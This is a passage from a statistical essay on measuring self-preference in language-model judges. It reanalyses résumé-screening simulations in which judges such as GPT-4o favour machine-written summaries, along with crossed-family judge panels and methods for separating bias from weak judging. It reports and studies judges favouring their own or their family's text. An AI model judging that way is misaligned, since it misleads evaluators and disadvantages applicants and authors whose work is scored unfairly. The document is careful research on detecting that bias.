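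The small models probably chose almost at random. Xu and colleagues picked them because they showed little self-preference, but a model that cannot tell good summaries from bad ones will also show little. The doubled gaps after voting, 44% to 55%, are close to the 50% that two coin tosses would produce, while the published 23% to 30% are well below it. This fits the idea that the coefficients are half-size, but only loosely, because the small models may have favoured one kind of summary and the regression includes controls.

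An employer would want to know whether either remedy led to better choices. A smaller gap does not show that it did, and a vote that overturns good verdicts as readily as bad ones could make the shortlist worse.

### Simulated shortlists

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring 30 times in each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's. The judge, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.3-70B, was given all ten summaries in random order and picked four.

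If the judge had no preference, the shortlist would contain two summaries of each kind on average. Machine summaries did better in every occupation, with the largest advantage in sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and automobile work. The paper reports that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. However, its chart labels these figures as the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so "more likely" again understates the difference. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points means that machine summaries took 80% of the places and human ones 20%, making an applicant with a machine summary four times as likely to be shortlisted.

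The advantage is still smaller than in the pairwise tests, where the same three judges picked their own text about 98% of the time. If a judge had always ranked the five machine summaries first, they would have filled all four places on every shortlist, leaving none for human summaries. The advantage is probably smaller because the pool contained five different people. When two summaries describe the same person, even a small advantage in wording can decide nearly every pair, but when they describe different people, the judge can also compare careers and skills. The pairwise gap therefore shows how consistently a judge prefers one version, but gives little indication of how large a difference between candidates that preference could outweigh.

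The simulation did not adjust for the quality of the summaries, and the only machine summaries in the pool came from the judge's own model. It therefore shows that applicants benefited from a machine summary, but not that the summary had to come from the employer's model. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's new summaries to its own, so an applicant screened by GPT-4o might have done better with DeepSeek.

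## What pseudo R-squared does and does not show

Xu and colleagues report a pseudo R-squared of 0.915 alongside GPT-4o's coefficient. A regression with no controls reaches 0.906 on the same data, so the 0.915 does not show that the controls explain 92% of the judge's choices, or that little of the quality gap is left over, as a reader used to linear regression might assume.

### Measured against a coin flip

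A choice model gives each pair a probability for the choice that the judge actually made. The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero if the model gave every actual choice a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the predictions get worse. McFadden's pseudo R-squared compares the fitted model's log-likelihood, LL, with that of a null model, LL₀:

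$$R^2=1-\frac{LL}{LL_0}$$

In a conditional logit for pairs, the null model sets every weight to zero. Both texts then have the same score, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and with n pairs

$$LL_0=n\ln 0.5=-n\ln 2$$

For the 2,245 résumé pairs, this is −1,556.1. GPT-4o's regression has a log-likelihood of −132.1, which gives 1 − 132.1/1,556.1 = 0.915.

Some other software uses a different null model. SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* defines LL₀ as the log-likelihood of a model that keeps its intercept. *gof*, a help page for a choice-modelling package in R, describes both null models as options, with equal shares as the default. When the judge's own text is always listed first, the intercept is the self indicator, so a researcher who fits the same model as an ordinary logistic regression may see 0.096 for GPT-4o instead of 0.915, although the coefficients and predictions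 are identical.

An earlier version of the résumé paper shows how a wrong null model can inflate pseudo R-squared. Xu and colleagues reported a value of 0.506 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which chose almost evenly between its own summaries and the human ones. The log-likelihood in the same table, −1,536.9, gives only 0.012 against the coin-flip null. A value of 0.506 results if LL₀ is −3,112, the coin-flip log-likelihood for 4,490 independent choices. The data had 4,490 rows but only 2,245 pairs, because each pair took up two rows. With LL₀ at −3,112, a judge that chose at random would score about 0.5. The latest version uses the correct null and reports 0.005 for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

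### Why it is not variance explained

In a linear regression, R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. Choice models have several substitutes for it. The table shows four of them for a model of GPT-4o's choices with the self indicator as the only predictor.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden | 1 − LL/LL₀ | 0.906 |
| Cox–Snell | 1 − exp(2(LL₀ − LL)/n) | 0.715 |
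| Nagelkerke | Cox–Snell divided by its maximum, here 0.75 | 0.954 |
| Tjur | Average predicted chance of picking its own text in pairs where the judge did so, minus the average in the other pairs | 0 |

For every pair, this model predicts a 98.8% chance that the judge picks its own text. It therefore doesn't distinguish the 27 pairs where GPT-4o picked the human summary from the other 2,218. Tjur's measure is zero because the model explains none of the variation between pairs. The other three measures are high because 98.8% is a much better prediction than 50%.

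Tjur's measure isn't a safe substitute either, because it depends on how the data are laid out. With one row per text instead of one per pair, it compares the chosen texts with the rejected ones, and its value for the same model is 0.952, the square of the parity gap.

A note from EPFL points out that McFadden's "rho-squared" is not the square of anything and that its value has no absolute interpretation. *Chapter 5 Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models*, from a TFResource course on travel modelling, says that there are no guidelines for what counts as a good value.

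### The résumé figures without any controls

The log-likelihood of the self-only model requires no regression software. If a judge picks its own text at a rate p, the best the self indicator can do is predict p for every pair, so

$$R^2_{\text{self}}=1+\frac{p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}$$

The number of pairs cancels, so pseudo R-squared depends only on the self-selection rate. It is 0 at 50%, 0.16 at 73%, 0.53 at 90% and 0.92 at 99%.

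Xu and colleagues publish the raw gaps precisely enough to recover how many times each judge picked its own summary over the human one. The table compares the self-only model with the published regression for three of the nine judges.

| Judge | Own text chosen, out of 2,245 | LL, self indicator alone | LL, with controls | R², self indicator alone | R², with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,218 | −146.2 | −132.1 | 0.906 | 0.915 |
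| Mistral-7B | 1,762 | −1,169.0 | −1,100.9 | 0.249 | 0.293 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1,087 | −1,555.0 | −1,547.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The large differences in pseudo R-squared between the judges come almost entirely from how one-sided their choices were. The controls add 0.009 for GPT-4o, 0.044 for Mistral-7B and 0.005 for LLaMA-3.2-1B. This comparison holds even if the published coefficients are half their proper size, because changing the units of the self indicator doesn't change the regression's predictions.

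In transport research, Tardiff's (1976) *Note on Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Probit and Logit Models* showed that the minimum pseudo R-squared depends on the proportions of people choosing each option, so values can't be compared between samples. In TFResource's example, 72% of commuters in the San Francisco area drive to work alone. A model that uses only the shares of the six ways to travel has a pseudo R-squared of 0.43, and adding travel time, cost and household income raises it to 0.50.

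TFResource therefore advises against the equal-shares null when the shares are very unequal, and prefers to measure improvement over the actual shares. Measured that way, the pseudo R-squared for the controls in the résumé study is 0.096 for GPT-4o, 0.058 for Mistral-7B and 0.005 for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The advice matters even more for self-preference than for transport planning, where the shares are a background fact. In a study of LLM judges, the judge's share for its own text is the result under investigation, so using a pseudo R-squared based on the equal-shares null to support that result counts the same observation twice.

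### High and low values

Suppose two judges each pick their own text in 950 of 1,000 pairs. The first compares texts of equal quality and strongly favours its own. The second is fair, but its texts are enough better that any fair judge would pick them 95% of the time. Both regressions have a log-likelihood of −198.5, a pseudo R-squared of 0.71 and a coefficient of 2.94. The fit does not distinguish a biased judge from a fair one, because it depends only on the choices and the predictions.

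A low pseudo R-squared does not invalidate a coefficient. If a judge picks its own text in 600 of 1,000 equally good pairs, the pseudo R-squared is only 0.03, but the coefficient of 0.41 is more than six standard errors from zero. In the résumé study, DeepSeek-V3's comparison of its own summaries with GPT-4o's has a pseudo R-squared of 0.064, but the coefficient is 0.242 with a standard error of 0.028. That preference is unlikely to be due to chance, though DeepSeek-V3's summaries may be better written.

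The reverse happens when GPT-4o compares its own summaries with LLaMA-3.3-70B's. The pseudo R-squared is higher, at 0.178, but the coefficient is 0.099 with a standard error of 0.084, too small to distinguish from zero. The self indicator alone would give a pseudo R-squared of 0.152, and the controls alone would give about 0.177, judging by the standard error. Authorship and the controls are therefore almost interchangeable as predictors of these choices, and the overall fit cannot be used to determine which of them explains the choices.

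A rise in pseudo R-squared also does not mean that the new controls measure quality. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, adding the correct quality label raises it from 0.16 to 0.44, but a variable that recorded one of the judge's tastes could raise it just as much. The judge's own quality scores would probably raise it even more, but they would also absorb the bias.

### Testing what the controls add

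The likelihood-ratio test measures the controls' contribution directly. The researcher fits the model with the self indicator alone, then the model with the controls as well, and calculates

$$\text{gain}=2\,(LL_{\text{with controls}}-LL_{\text{self alone}})$$

Controls with no real effect also improve the fit slightly, because the regression can match some of their random variation to the choices. If all k controls are of this kind, twice the gain in log-likelihood averages about k and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With 18 such controls, it exceeds 28.9 in about 5% of studies.

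| Judge | Gain from the controls |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 136.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 14.6 |

Xu and colleagues describe their controls by category, with examples, but do not say how many each regression contains. GPT-4o's gain would be significant with 17 or fewer controls (the cut-off for 17 is 27.6) but not with 18 or more. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers kept only the most informative predictors. If they selected those predictors using the same choices, the usual cut-off is too low and the evidence that the controls matter for GPT-4o is even weaker. In contrast, the single quality label in the invented data has a gain of 390 against a cut-off of 3.8.

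GPT-4o's gain may be small because the controls have little to do with what it responded to, or because it chose too few human summaries to show a relationship. It chose only 27, so even perfect controls could have gained no more than 292. GPT-4o's controls achieved nearly a tenth of their maximum, a larger fraction than Mistral-7B's, although the evidence for Mistral-7B's controls is far stronger. Under either explanation, GPT-4o's small gain does not support a claim that the regression has removed the quality gap.

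The adjusted version of McFadden's measure is a rougher form of the same check. It subtracts the number of estimated weights from the log-likelihood before dividing by LL₀. With 18 controls, GPT-4o's adjusted value would be 0.903, lower than the 0.905 for the self indicator alone.

The chi-squared cut-off assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, it is safer to test the controls jointly with standard errors clustered by prompt.

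### Predicting new verdicts

A model can also prove its worth on pairs that played no part in fitting it. The usual score is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Guessing 50% every time gives a log-loss of 0.693, and lower is better. The following procedure compares the self-only model with the full one:

```
divide the prompts at random into five groups
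for each group:
    fit both models to the pairs from the other four groups
    for each pair in this group:
        p = predicted probability of the judge's actual choice
        record -ln(p) for each model
average the recorded losses for each model
```

Researchers have to split the data by prompt or by résumé. If pairs from the same prompt were in both the fitting and the testing data, the model could benefit because one of the test texts was already in the fitting data. Researchers must also repeat any feature selection in each round, using only the fitting data.

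On the data used for fitting, the controls lower GPT-4o's log-loss from 0.065 to 0.059 and Mistral-7B's from 0.521 to 0.490. To estimate the improvement on an equally large sample of new pairs, the approximation behind the Akaike information criterion subtracts about one unit of log-likelihood per added weight from the improvement on the fitting data. The controls improve GPT-4o's log-likelihood by 14.1 on the fitting data, so if there were 18 of them, they would probably make predictions on the new sample slightly worse, by about 4 units. For Mistral-7B, 18 controls would still improve predictions by about 50 units. The approximation is rough for GPT-4o because the model picked so few human summaries, so a held-out test would be worth running.

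### Calibration where it matters

A statistical model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the choices occur. For example, the judge should pick its own text in about 80% of the pairs where the model predicts an 80% chance of that. Researchers can check this by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction in each group with the actual rate. Comparing the overall averages on the fitting data doesn't test calibration, because a model with a constant term always reproduces the judge's self-selection rate exactly on that data.

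The pairs in which the controls favour neither text matter most for measuring self-preference, because the coefficient of the self indicator estimates how strongly the judge favours its own text in those pairs. To find them, the researcher multiplies each measured difference between the two texts by its weight, adds up the results and selects the pairs with totals near zero.

By the published formula, GPT-4o's published coefficient of 2.305 implies that it would pick its own summary in 91% of such pairs, so it should have picked the human summary about 18 times in 200. If the true coefficient is twice as large, it should have picked the human summary only about 2 times in 200. Counting how often it did would show which coefficient is closer to the truth.

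### Whether the controls predict human choices

Good predictions of the judge's verdicts are evidence only about the judge. A judge that consistently favors long sentences will favor them in new pairs too, so a control for sentence length could pass every test above without measuring quality. Comparing the control with human choices is one way to check whether it measures quality.

The first step is to fit a regression to people's choices between the same kinds of texts, with an author indicator and the same controls. The regression needs the indicator because the controls might predict those choices only by distinguishing machine text from human text. The likelihood-ratio gain over a model with only the author indicator then shows whether the controls explain people's preferences among texts from the same sources.

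This takes hundreds of labelled pairs if there are many controls. With fewer, the researcher can use the weights from the judge's regression, leaving out the self indicator, to calculate one total for each pair, then count how often people preferred the text that the total favours. Agreement near 50% would suggest that the controls mainly capture the judge's tastes. With 30 labelled pairs, chance alone could produce agreement from about 32% to 68%, and with 180 pairs from about 43% to 57%. Xu and colleagues collected human choices for six kinds of comparison but do not report such a test.

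If the controls predict human choices, it is better to estimate their weights from those choices than from the judge's verdicts. The researcher fits the weights on the human-labelled pairs, uses them to calculate a single quality score for each text, and enters the difference in scores as the only quality control in the regression of the judge's verdicts. That regression estimates how strongly the judge responds to the score, but the human choices determine which features count as quality. A feature that people ignore gets a weight near zero, so the judge's preference for it stays in the self-preference estimate. The score still leaves out any quality that the features cannot measure.

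## Comparing several judges on the same pairs

A researcher can remove the effect of a quality gap between two texts, without measuring the gap, by having two judges compare the same pair. The gap is the same for both judges, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one judge's log-odds from the other's.

### Subtracting one judge's log-odds from another's

Suppose models A and B each write a text for every prompt, and each model then judges all the pairs. Let q be the quality advantage of A's texts in log-odds, and let s_A and s_B be the two judges' self-preferences. Judge A's self-preference helps A's text and judge B's works against it, so their log-odds of picking A's text are

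$$L_A=q+s_A,\qquad L_B=q-s_B$$

Subtracting removes q:

$$L_A-L_B=s_A+s_B$$

For example, let q be 0.8, s_A 0.3 and s_B 0.2. Judge A picks its own text 75% of the time (log-odds 1.1), and judge B picks A's text 65% of the time (log-odds 0.6). Judge B therefore picks its own text in only 35% of pairs and would appear biased against its own text if it were the only judge. The difference between the two log-odds is 0.5, which correctly equals the sum of the two self-preferences, s_A + s_B.

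Dividing that total between the two judges requires a third judge that is neutral between A and B. Its log-odds would equal q, which is 0.8, giving 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 for A and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for B. If the third judge instead leaned towards A's texts by 0.2, its log-odds would be 1.0, and the same calculation would give 0.1 and 0.4. The sum would still be 0.5, so these verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

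A second judge helps because a text's quality stays the same while the self indicator changes from one judge to the other. More verdicts from a single judge cannot replace the second judge, for the same reason that more pairs could not split the constant in the conditional logit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that this limit applies to a judge's preference for any fixed feature of texts whose quality is unknown. On 48 sets of real verdicts, all values of the bias coefficient fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

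### The résumé judges against each other

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B each compare its own new résumé summaries with those of the other two, so both models in each pairing judged the same texts. The table shows the raw gaps converted to log-odds of picking the summary by the model named first.

| Authors of the two summaries | Judged by the first author | Judged by the second author | Sum of self-preferences |
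|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1.68 | 0.13 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.97 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek picked its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, but GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's even more often, 70% of the time, so this pair gives no sign of net self-preference. In the published coefficients with controls, GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's text (0.361) is also larger than DeepSeek's preference for its own (0.242).

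The study has no neutral judge, because each model judged only pairs that contained its own text. One can still separate the three self-preferences by assuming that each is the same against both other models. The three sums then contain only three unknowns, and the solution is 0.14 for DeepSeek, −0.40 for GPT-4o and 1.40 for LLaMA.

LLaMA's figure is hard to believe because LLaMA chose almost evenly in both of its comparisons, which under this calculation means that a large bias happened to cancel a large quality gap both times. More likely, LLaMA responded weakly to the differences between machine-written summaries. The study's controls also hardly predicted LLaMA's choices, with a pseudo R-squared of 0.004 against GPT-4o and 0.010 against DeepSeek. This weak response would have to be specific to close pairs, since LLaMA picked its own summaries over human ones 98% of the time.

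The implied quality gaps are also inconsistent. DeepSeek is 0.43 ahead of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o is 1.37 ahead of LLaMA, so DeepSeek should be 1.80 ahead of LLaMA, but the implied gap for that pair is 1.53. Checking the additive model this way requires at least three judges.

LLaMA was more decisive about the reworded summaries. The published coefficients give summed self-preferences of 0.04 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, 0.30 for DeepSeek and LLaMA, and 0.18 for GPT-4o and LLaMA. Solving for each judge gives LLaMA a self-preference of 0.22 and the other two values close to zero. If the coefficients are half their proper size, LLaMA's self-preference would be 0.43. This is better evidence than the 1.40, but each judge had its own regression, and the controls may have removed more of the quality gap for one judge than for another. In that case, the subtraction would not fully remove the effect of quality.

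### Judges that respond more or less strongly to quality

The subtraction assumes that a given quality gap moves both judges' log-odds by the same amount. A judge that chooses partly at random, or often follows position, has log-odds closer to zero. If k is a judge's sensitivity, the difference becomes

$$L_A-L_B=(k_A-k_B)\,q+s_A+s_B$$

Suppose neither judge has any self-preference, A's texts are better by 1.5, and the judges' sensitivities are 1 for A and 0.4 for B. Their log-odds of preferring A's text are then 1.5 and 0.6, and subtracting the second from the first wrongly gives a total self-preference of 0.9. The error is positive whenever the better writer is also the more sensitive judge, which is probably the usual case.

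Unequal sensitivity to quality can also hide self-preference, so the negative sum doesn't prove that both judges are fair. If GPT-4o responded to quality twice as strongly as DeepSeek, a quality gap of 0.465 and a self-preference of 0.104 in each judge would produce the 0.57 and 0.83 in the table.

Pairs written by other models can show how sensitive each judge is, because neither judge wrote any of the texts. If GPT-4o's log-odds on such pairs were consistently twice DeepSeek's, the researcher would divide GPT-4o's log-odds by two before subtracting. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the sensitivity of each judge on a panel by giving it its own multiplier in a Bradley–Terry model. The multipliers are relative to one another and measure how sharply a judge follows the panel's ranking, so a high value does not mean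 the judge is right. *Who can we trust?* (2026) compares a similar model with a version that uses human judgments to calibrate each judge's probabilities.

Differences in sensitivity are also a problem for simpler panel comparisons. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated separate Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts, then compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating it received from the other judges. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, the difference ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. These percentages have no fixed meaning, because adding the same number to every Elo rating changes them without changing any predicted win rate. If GLM-4-Flash judged partly at random, its ratings would also be closer together, and a low-ranked model with such ratings would rate itself higher than the other judges did, even without any self-preference.

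Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to pull the judges' ratings towards their average. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on a separate set of 100 prompts. It also shrank the judges' deviations when rating their own models, but training towards a common average would do that even if the average were unfair. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the average will contain it.

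### When a difference of taste looks like bias

Two equally sensitive judges can apply different standards of quality even when authorship doesn't affect their judgments. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a coding expert and two general-purpose judges. The judges compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert's log-odds for the correct answer are 0.5, and those of each general-purpose judge are −1.75.

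Suppose the expert had written the correct answer itself. Comparing the expert with either of the other judges would then give a self-preference of 0.5 − (−1.75) = 2.25, even though the expert picked the better program for the right reason. Adding more general-purpose judges would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias.

The model that Yu and colleagues propose has a term for each kind of disagreement. For judge k and texts i and j,

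$$\text{log-odds}_k(i\text{ over }j)=\gamma_k(\mu_i-\mu_j)+u_k(v_i-v_j)$$

Here μ is the panel's consensus score for a text and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to that consensus. In the last term, which covers systematic disagreement, v is the text's position on some dimension, such as correctness versus polish, and u_k is the weight the judge gives that dimension. The full model allows several such dimensions. Self-preference would appear as disagreement concentrated on the judge's own texts, but so would a taste that no other judge on the panel shares and that the judge also follows when it writes. The researchers therefore use the model to locate possible self- or family-preference and do not treat what they find as a general result.

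Human readers or checked answers are needed to show whether such a taste tracks quality.

### Four families in a crossed panel

Awuni and colleagues used the largest design of this kind to measure judges' preference for their own model family. In their crossed panel, every judge evaluated the same pairs. The families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The combination of 194 open-ended prompts, six pairings of families, two orders and four judges gave 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output, so the results concern family preference rather than strict self-preference.

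The basic quantity is P(j, c), the average support that judge family j gives to author family c. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Every comparison hands out exactly one point, so each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5. The researchers write

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where b_c is the general strength of family c's texts and γ_jc is anything particular to that judge and that family. Both add up to zero across the families.

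The obvious measure of bias compares families within a judge, by subtracting the judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own. If the judge's support for its own family is x above 0.5, the other three must average x/3 below it. The difference is therefore

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$$

for family f. The strength b_f stays in, which explains the measure's correlation of 0.95 with ability. Comparing judges within a family avoids the problem. Subtracting the other three judges' average support for family f from its own judge's support leaves

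$$\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

because all four judges evaluated the same texts. This is the earlier subtraction applied to average support and extended to four judges. The table shows both measures. Ability is on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Family | Ability | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Difference within the judge | Lift between judges (95% interval) |
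|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.190 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 0.052 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Gemma | −0.060 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | −0.182 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

Qwen's strength raised its within-judge figure by 8.4 points, and Yi's weakness lowered its figure by 8.0. The average lift was 6.7 points (5.3 to 8.4), and the lifts no longer rose with ability.

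### What the lift contains

A family's lift includes some of the other judges' bias. If judge j gives its own family an extra t_j of support, the other three families each lose t_j/3. Family f then gains from its own judge and loses under the other three, so its lift is

$$t_f+\tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{j\neq f}t_j$$

Solving this for the published lifts gives a bonus of 6.9 points from Gemma's judge, 6.0 each from Qwen's and Yi's, and only 1.3 from Llama's. The average is 5.1 instead of 6.7. The published intervals are wide enough that Llama's bonus could easily be zero. The calculation assumes that the judges disagree only about their own families, so it is just a guide to how much it matters whether the other judges are neutral.

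Sensitivity affects the lifts as well. A judge that chose at random would give every family 50% support. Yi's judge gave its own family 49.7%, while the other judges gave it 42.1%, so random choice would explain Yi's whole lift. Yi's support for each of the other three families would show whether this happened, because an insensitive judge would put all of them near 50%.

Indifference cannot explain the result for Gemma, whose judge gave its own family 54.3% while the other judges gave it less than half. Qwen's lift could come from unusual sensitivity, since its family is the strongest, but its judge would have to be about 2.7 times as sensitive as the average of the others. The difference in consistency was smaller than that: when the order changed, Qwen's judge kept the same verdict on 58% of pairs, compared with about 40% for the others.

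The average lift was similar in most of Awuni and colleagues' checks. It was 6.2 points on 62 prompts they had set aside in advance and 6.6 when smaller judges repeated the work at higher numerical precision, though the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero with the smaller judges. Across 72 versions of the analysis, with different prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen's judge reduced the average to 3.7, while removing any other judge kept it at 7.1 or higher.

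The small number of families limits how far the result generalises. The published p-value of 0.0002 comes from shuffling the data prompt by prompt, and it makes chance variation between prompts an unlikely explanation of the result. A coarser test, which shuffled the family labels, gave a p-value of 0.038. If each shuffle reassigned the four labels, there were only 24 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.04.

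### Why the quality controls changed so little

Awuni and colleagues' same-family coefficient rose from 0.270 to 0.301 when they added controls. One control, Bradley–Terry ability, came from the same panel and might have contained the panel's bias, so they recalculated the ability scores without the 2,328 observations in which the judge shared a family with one author. The scores hardly changed, and the coefficient with this control was 0.271.

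To get an outside label, the study also had three researchers trained in language processing compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the texts. One left no notes and agreed poorly with the others, so the study dropped that annotator under rules set in advance. The remaining two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, adding the human label raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

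The crossed design makes this stability almost inevitable, so it is not strong evidence against quality as the cause of the effect. Suppose people preferred Qwen's text to Yi's in one pair. The human label then favors the same-family text when Qwen is the judge and counts equally against it when Yi is the judge. Across the four judges, the label is uncorrelated with the same-family indicator, so controlling for the label cannot remove a quality advantage. The small rises are expected from non-collapsibility alone.

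The argument against a quality confound therefore rests on the design, and the human label adds little to it. The regression gave all four judges the same weight for the human label, so it can't rule out a difference in taste. Qwen's judge might value something that Qwen's texts do well but the other judges and the two annotators overlook. The human label is also noisy. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and the panel's verdict matched their consensus only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label.

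### Adding likelihood to the regression

A text's predictability differs from judge to judge, so controlling for it can change the family coefficient. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each text. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for texts from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other texts, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25.

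Adding the likelihood advantage (one text's average log-probability minus the other's) to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, though it remained significant (p = 0.006). The odds advantage of a same-family text fell from 35% to 12%. An increase of one standard deviation in likelihood advantage added 0.144 to the log-odds.

The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, for three reasons. Non-collapsibility alone can change the coefficient. Another factor, such as shared training data, could make a judge both better at predicting its family's texts and more likely to prefer them. Predictable texts may also be better in ways the judge is right to value. To test the causal claim directly, the researchers propose an experiment that changes a text's predictability while holding its quality fixed.

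The 61% reduction may also depend on the 400-character limit. The opening of an answer is often its most formulaic part, and the researchers have not tested whether longer excerpts give the same result.

### Ratings with an outside reference

The regression in *Play Favorites* handles differences in strictness and sensitivity by giving every judge its own line. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate everyone's answers on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people rated the same answers, and their average served as the reference score S. Leaving out a term for each quality, the model is

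$$\text{rating}_{jm}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_jS_m+\gamma_j\,\text{own}_{jm}+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\text{family}_{jm}$$

for judge j and an answer by model m. The judge's strictness is δ_j, and β_j is its sensitivity to the reference score. The coefficient γ_j is the bonus for its own answers, and λ is the bonus that judges from family F(j) give to other models in their family. A lenient judge has a high δ_j for every author, so its leniency does not count as self-preference.

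Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two GPT judges each gave their own answers a bonus, which was largest on factual correctness. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models, with most average ratings between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 0.02, about the size of the bonus, so self-preference could decide which of them ranked first.

The researchers also replaced the human scores with ratings from third-party judges. They took each model family in turn as the judge, removed its own answers from the data so that it had none to favour, and used its average ratings of the remaining answers as the reference. The results were similar to those with human scores, and controlling for length changed little.

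A noisy reference could produce part of this pattern. The three people's ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If alpha approximates the reliability of one person's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54, and the regression leaves nearly half of each quality gap uncorrected. Strong models would then appear to overrate their own answers, and weak models to underrate theirs. Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models, did have a negative bonus. However, alpha is low partly because almost all the ratings were high, and all three people gave the same rating 81% of the time. Llama 3 8B's negative result also came largely from faithfulness to the source, where people saw little difference between the models.

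One could address this objection with the same data, because all nine judges rated the same answers. Adding a term for each author would account for any quality that the human scores missed, provided the judges agreed about it. As in the crossed panel, the bonus γ_j would then measure how much higher judge j rates its own answers than expected from the other judges' ratings.

### Comparing estimates of family preference

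A family coefficient is hard to interpret if all the verdicts come from one family of judges. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add a family term to a Bradley–Terry model of GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. They estimate it at 0.411, which would multiply the odds that a GPT model's answer wins by 1.5, but give no interval. If no judge from another family was included, this bonus cannot be separated from the GPT models' ability. The split between the two would then depend on the penalty used to keep coefficients small. They also report that the models from the judge's provider moved up the most after the correction, although removing a bonus should have moved them down.

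Studies with several judge families agree more closely, at least about which families show self-preference. On the medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues used, Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Llama also had the smallest lift in the crossed panel and no family bonus in the ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected. The three studies used different tasks and different measures of quality, so an error in any one measure is unlikely to explain the weak result for Llama. They are weaker evidence about newer models, because developers can change a family's training data and methods between releases.

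## Testing whether the judge is biased or only unsure

Comparisons between judges are unreliable when one judge is less able than another. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the same judge and changing the author of the text. Roytburg and colleagues do this by measuring how much more a judge favours its own wrong answers than those of a matched substitute. This separates a judge that favours its own wrong answers because they are its own from one that cannot tell which answer is wrong.

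### Why failed questions look like self-preference

On tasks with checkable answers, the harmful rate covers only questions the judge failed, and a model that cannot solve a problem is usually poor at grading solutions to it. Across the 11 judges that Chen and colleagues tested, accuracy at the task correlated with accuracy as a judge at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that the link also holds for individual questions, as a judge can agree well with people overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer itself.

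Suppose a judge solves 900 of 1,000 problems and, on those, always correctly picks its own solution as better than the rival's. The rival solves the other 100, and on those the judge picks at random. It picks its own wrong answer 50 times, so its harmful rate is 50%. Its self-selection rate is 95% when it should be 90%, which gives a bias of 5 points even though authorship did not affect its choices.

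Judges may also be too generous to wrong answers from any author. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. We should therefore expect a harmful rate above zero from any fallible judge.

### The test step by step

The researcher keeps only the questions where the judge's answer lost to the rival's according to the outside label. The matched substitutes for each question are other models' answers that also lost to the same rival answer.

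The judge then compares its own answer and each substitute with the rival's. Roytburg and colleagues use the vote probabilities, averaged over both orders.

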